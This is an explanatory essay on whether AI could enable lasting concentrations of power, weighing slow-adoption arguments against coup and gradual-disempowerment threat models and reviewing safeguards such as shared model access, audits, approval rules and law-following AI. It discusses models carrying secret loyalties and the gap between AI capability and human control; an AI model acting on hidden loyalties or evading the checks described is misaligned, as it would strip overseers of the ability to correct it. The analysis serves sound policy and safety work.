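Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives several reasons to expect AI's effects on society to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that different things limit the speed of each stage. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but many people who try AI tools probably still don't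 rely on them.

They also point out that practice in the real world is slow and expensive. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their cars through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because early versions weren't safe to release onto the roads. The same limit would probably apply to robot soldiers, since a general can't learn how they behave in a crowded city from a simulation.

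Hadshar worries that existing checks on power, from courts to social norms, developed over centuries to constrain people working at human speed. A company with millions of fast AI workers could find ways around them before anyone responded. She also doubts that people will coordinate well just because it is in their interest. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she notes that companies and governments are already racing for dominance in AI, although almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power.

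Institutions can sometimes build checks that work at machine speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people adapt. But the regulators acted after the crash, and they could do so because they still had their authority. A group that seized a government would presumably not let anyone introduce new checks afterwards.

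The two sides are also partly talking about different kinds of adoption. Figures for the whole economy average over millions of firms that have little reason to hurry, but AI might concentrate power even if it spread quickly through only one army, security service or company. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument applies better to gradual economic dominance than to a coup.

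They have since made a related distinction themselves in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They mean cyberattacks and biological weapons, but someone plotting a coup would be in a similar position, at least until they had to run the country.

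Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, anyone who seized power would still need officials to run the country, perhaps for longer than they expected, and some of those officials could refuse to cooperate.

The disagreement has narrowed in 2026. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take that possibility seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly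 and plan to repeat the tests with better models, so this result may not last.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that institutions will need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. So even the people best known for expecting slow change expect that society will need deliberate effort to correct itself. Slow adoption gives people time, but they could still waste it, as Britain did for most of the 115 years it took to remove the hereditary peers.

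### Asking how, step by step

Two papers from 2026 criticise predictions of catastrophe for not explaining how it would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument for each of three steps to permanent disempowerment: people transfer important decisions to AI, they lose meaningful influence as a result, and then they lose every realistic way of getting it back.

This matters because a chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of the three steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three is

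0.7³ ≈ 0.34

or 34%. On the other hand, there may be more than one route to the same outcome. With two independent routes of 34% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking one pathway says little about the total risk until someone has examined the others.

They are similarly careful about the idea that AI is outrunning our ability to control it. They write the gap between the two as

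G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and C_control for people's ability to understand, limit and stop them. If the first grows faster, the gap widens. But controls may still be adequate while it widens, and a gap that stays the same may already be too large. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can look up G and say how close a society is to losing control. The same caution applies to k in the hazard model.

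Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more sociological criticism of gradual scenarios, including *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that these scenarios contain plenty of feedback, but all of it makes matters worse. As people lose their jobs and influence, hardly anyone in the scenarios organises, strikes or votes for a party that promises to stop these losses. He considers this implausible because major technological changes have usually provoked conflict, which can redirect or reverse them.

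Jedlička also emphasises that people respond to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. He thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI exists. If he is right, people may resist concentrated power at the best time, while they still have jobs and votes to resist with.

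This is a good reason to doubt that society would drift into disempowerment without a fight. It shows that people are likely to resist, but not that they would win. About half of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's data failed, even though the rulers they opposed still needed human police and workers. Jedlička includes lock-in among the mechanisms he wants researchers to study, so he doesn't claim that conflict always ends well.

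80,000 Hours warns that if everyone thinks rivals are about to take control, some powerful people may try to take it first. Expecting power to correct itself could also make correction less likely. Earlier corrections happened because people organised and took risks, and they have less reason to do so if they think correction will happen anyway.

### Keeping power contestable by design

If AI would weaken the mechanisms that removed earlier rulers, societies could try to build replacements. In the model, these would need to keep the hazard, the yearly chance that the group in charge is removed, above some minimum. An arrangement that kept this chance at 2%, however capable the group's AI became, would remove half of such groups within about 35 years. Elections that really transferred control would make the yearly chance much higher.

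Four kinds of proposal come up often, and each would replace something that rulers' dependence on other people used to provide.

The first is to share access to strong models. States and companies have limited dominant rivals partly by copying their weapons and products. Shared access would preserve their ability to do so when a leader could otherwise keep its best AI to itself. 80,000 Hours proposes wide access where it is safe and, where it isn't, access for several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

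Broad access alone would leave large differences in power. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) calls broad access necessary to avoid extreme concentration but warns policymakers not to assume that it makes people equal. One group could still afford to run far more copies of an AI system than another. Sharing access also gives power to whoever decides which bodies count as trusted, and to any government that hosts the data centres, because it could threaten to switch them off.

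Access to strong models also helps people who want to build weapons, which creates pressure to restrict it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that serious restrictions would need a licensing system in which the government decides which models anyone may release. They expect those powers to keep growing as new technologies arrive. A country trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists could therefore give its own executive more control over the technology most useful for entrenching power.

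Transparency would replace a safeguard that nobody designed. Large conspiracies used to need many people, and any of them might talk. If each participant has a 2% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one of a hundred does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With five participants and a large AI workforce, it falls to about 10%. To make up for the missing witnesses, 80,000 Hours proposes requiring companies to disclose what their models can do and how they use them, protecting whistleblowers, and having auditors check models for secret loyalties.

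Companies may find it hard to disclose enough without revealing secrets that help foreign spies, and an audit might miss a well-hidden loyalty. People also need the power to act on what they learn. The Russian volunteers who found hundreds of cases of ballot-stuffing had good evidence but no institution that would act on it.

Hadshar gives a less obvious example of how audits could shift power. A well-meaning company might secretly build its military systems so that it could disable them if a president used them to seize power. An audit that found and removed this feature would protect the country from the company, but it would also remove a safeguard against the president. Most people would probably still prefer the audit, since a company that could secretly disable military systems could do so for worse purposes, but the country would then need some other check on the president.

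Requiring several parties to approve a decision would replace the delay and resistance that officials could provide when a leader needed thousands of people to carry out a plan. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes that the executive branch be required to get Congress's approval before it deploys AI in certain high-risk ways. Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice that goes into such a system, and LawAI thinks relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* recommends mandatory delays and multi-step approval for AI-driven decisions with large or irreversible consequences.

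This only works if the people approving are independent of each other. Nearly all the elected leaders in Kaufman's study who seriously weakened democracy had a majority in parliament, which would presumably have approved whatever they wanted. The approvers might also rely on AI advice from the company whose system they were judging. If they had to review thousands of decisions, they would probably stop reading them properly. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly criticize schemes that require a human to approve everything an AI system does.

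Approval rules can entrench power as well as limit it. In Hungary, a two-thirds requirement protected Fidesz's laws until an opponent won a huge majority. If switching off a government AI system needed the same approvals as switching it on, a small group could block the shutdown of a harmful system. It would be safer to require many approvals to deploy a system and only a few to suspend it. But anyone who could suspend it alone could threaten to do so, which would give them great leverage, particularly in wartime.

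Training AI to follow the law would replace the check provided by soldiers and officials who refuse illegal orders. 80,000 Hours suggests strengthening this safeguard by having testers examine the documents that describe how a model should behave, looking for ways someone could use the model to seize power.

A model may lack the information to identify what its work is for, however. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a criminal who uses AI to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Collecting public information and writing a persuasive message are ordinary tasks, and only the criminal's plan makes them harmful. Someone planning a coup could similarly divide it into a troop schedule, a list of radio stations and a software update, and give each task to a separate copy of the model. Human conspirators have hidden plans from their subordinates in the same way, but soldiers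 usually realized what was happening once they arrived at parliament. AI systems would also need enough information to detect the plan, and giving one system that much information creates its own opportunities for surveillance.

Law-following AI also gives more power to whoever makes and interprets the law. That may be worthwhile in a country with independent courts. But where one party controls parliament and the judges, AI that always obeys the law would enforce that party's wishes more reliably than people have. The companies that train the models would also gain influence, because no law covers every situation, and training determines what a model does in situations the law doesn't cover.

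These measures could support each other. An auditor with a strong model would be better at finding hidden loyalties, and a legislature that knew what the executive's systems could do would be harder to fool. But people in authority can remove any of these safeguards that become inconvenient. A safeguard is likely to last only if enough others would notice its removal and could impose serious consequences, so a country would need to set it up while people outside the leading group still had some power.

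Waiting until the danger is obvious would therefore be risky. LawAI argues that building the institutions to govern transformative AI will take years, so society should start before the technology arrives. Hadshar sees one reason for hope if AI takes over office work before manual work. Electricians and builders could then become more valuable for a while, because companies would need them to build data centres and power stations. By striking, those workers could delay the machines that might later replace them, and they could use that leverage to demand a lasting share in controlling AI as well as higher wages.
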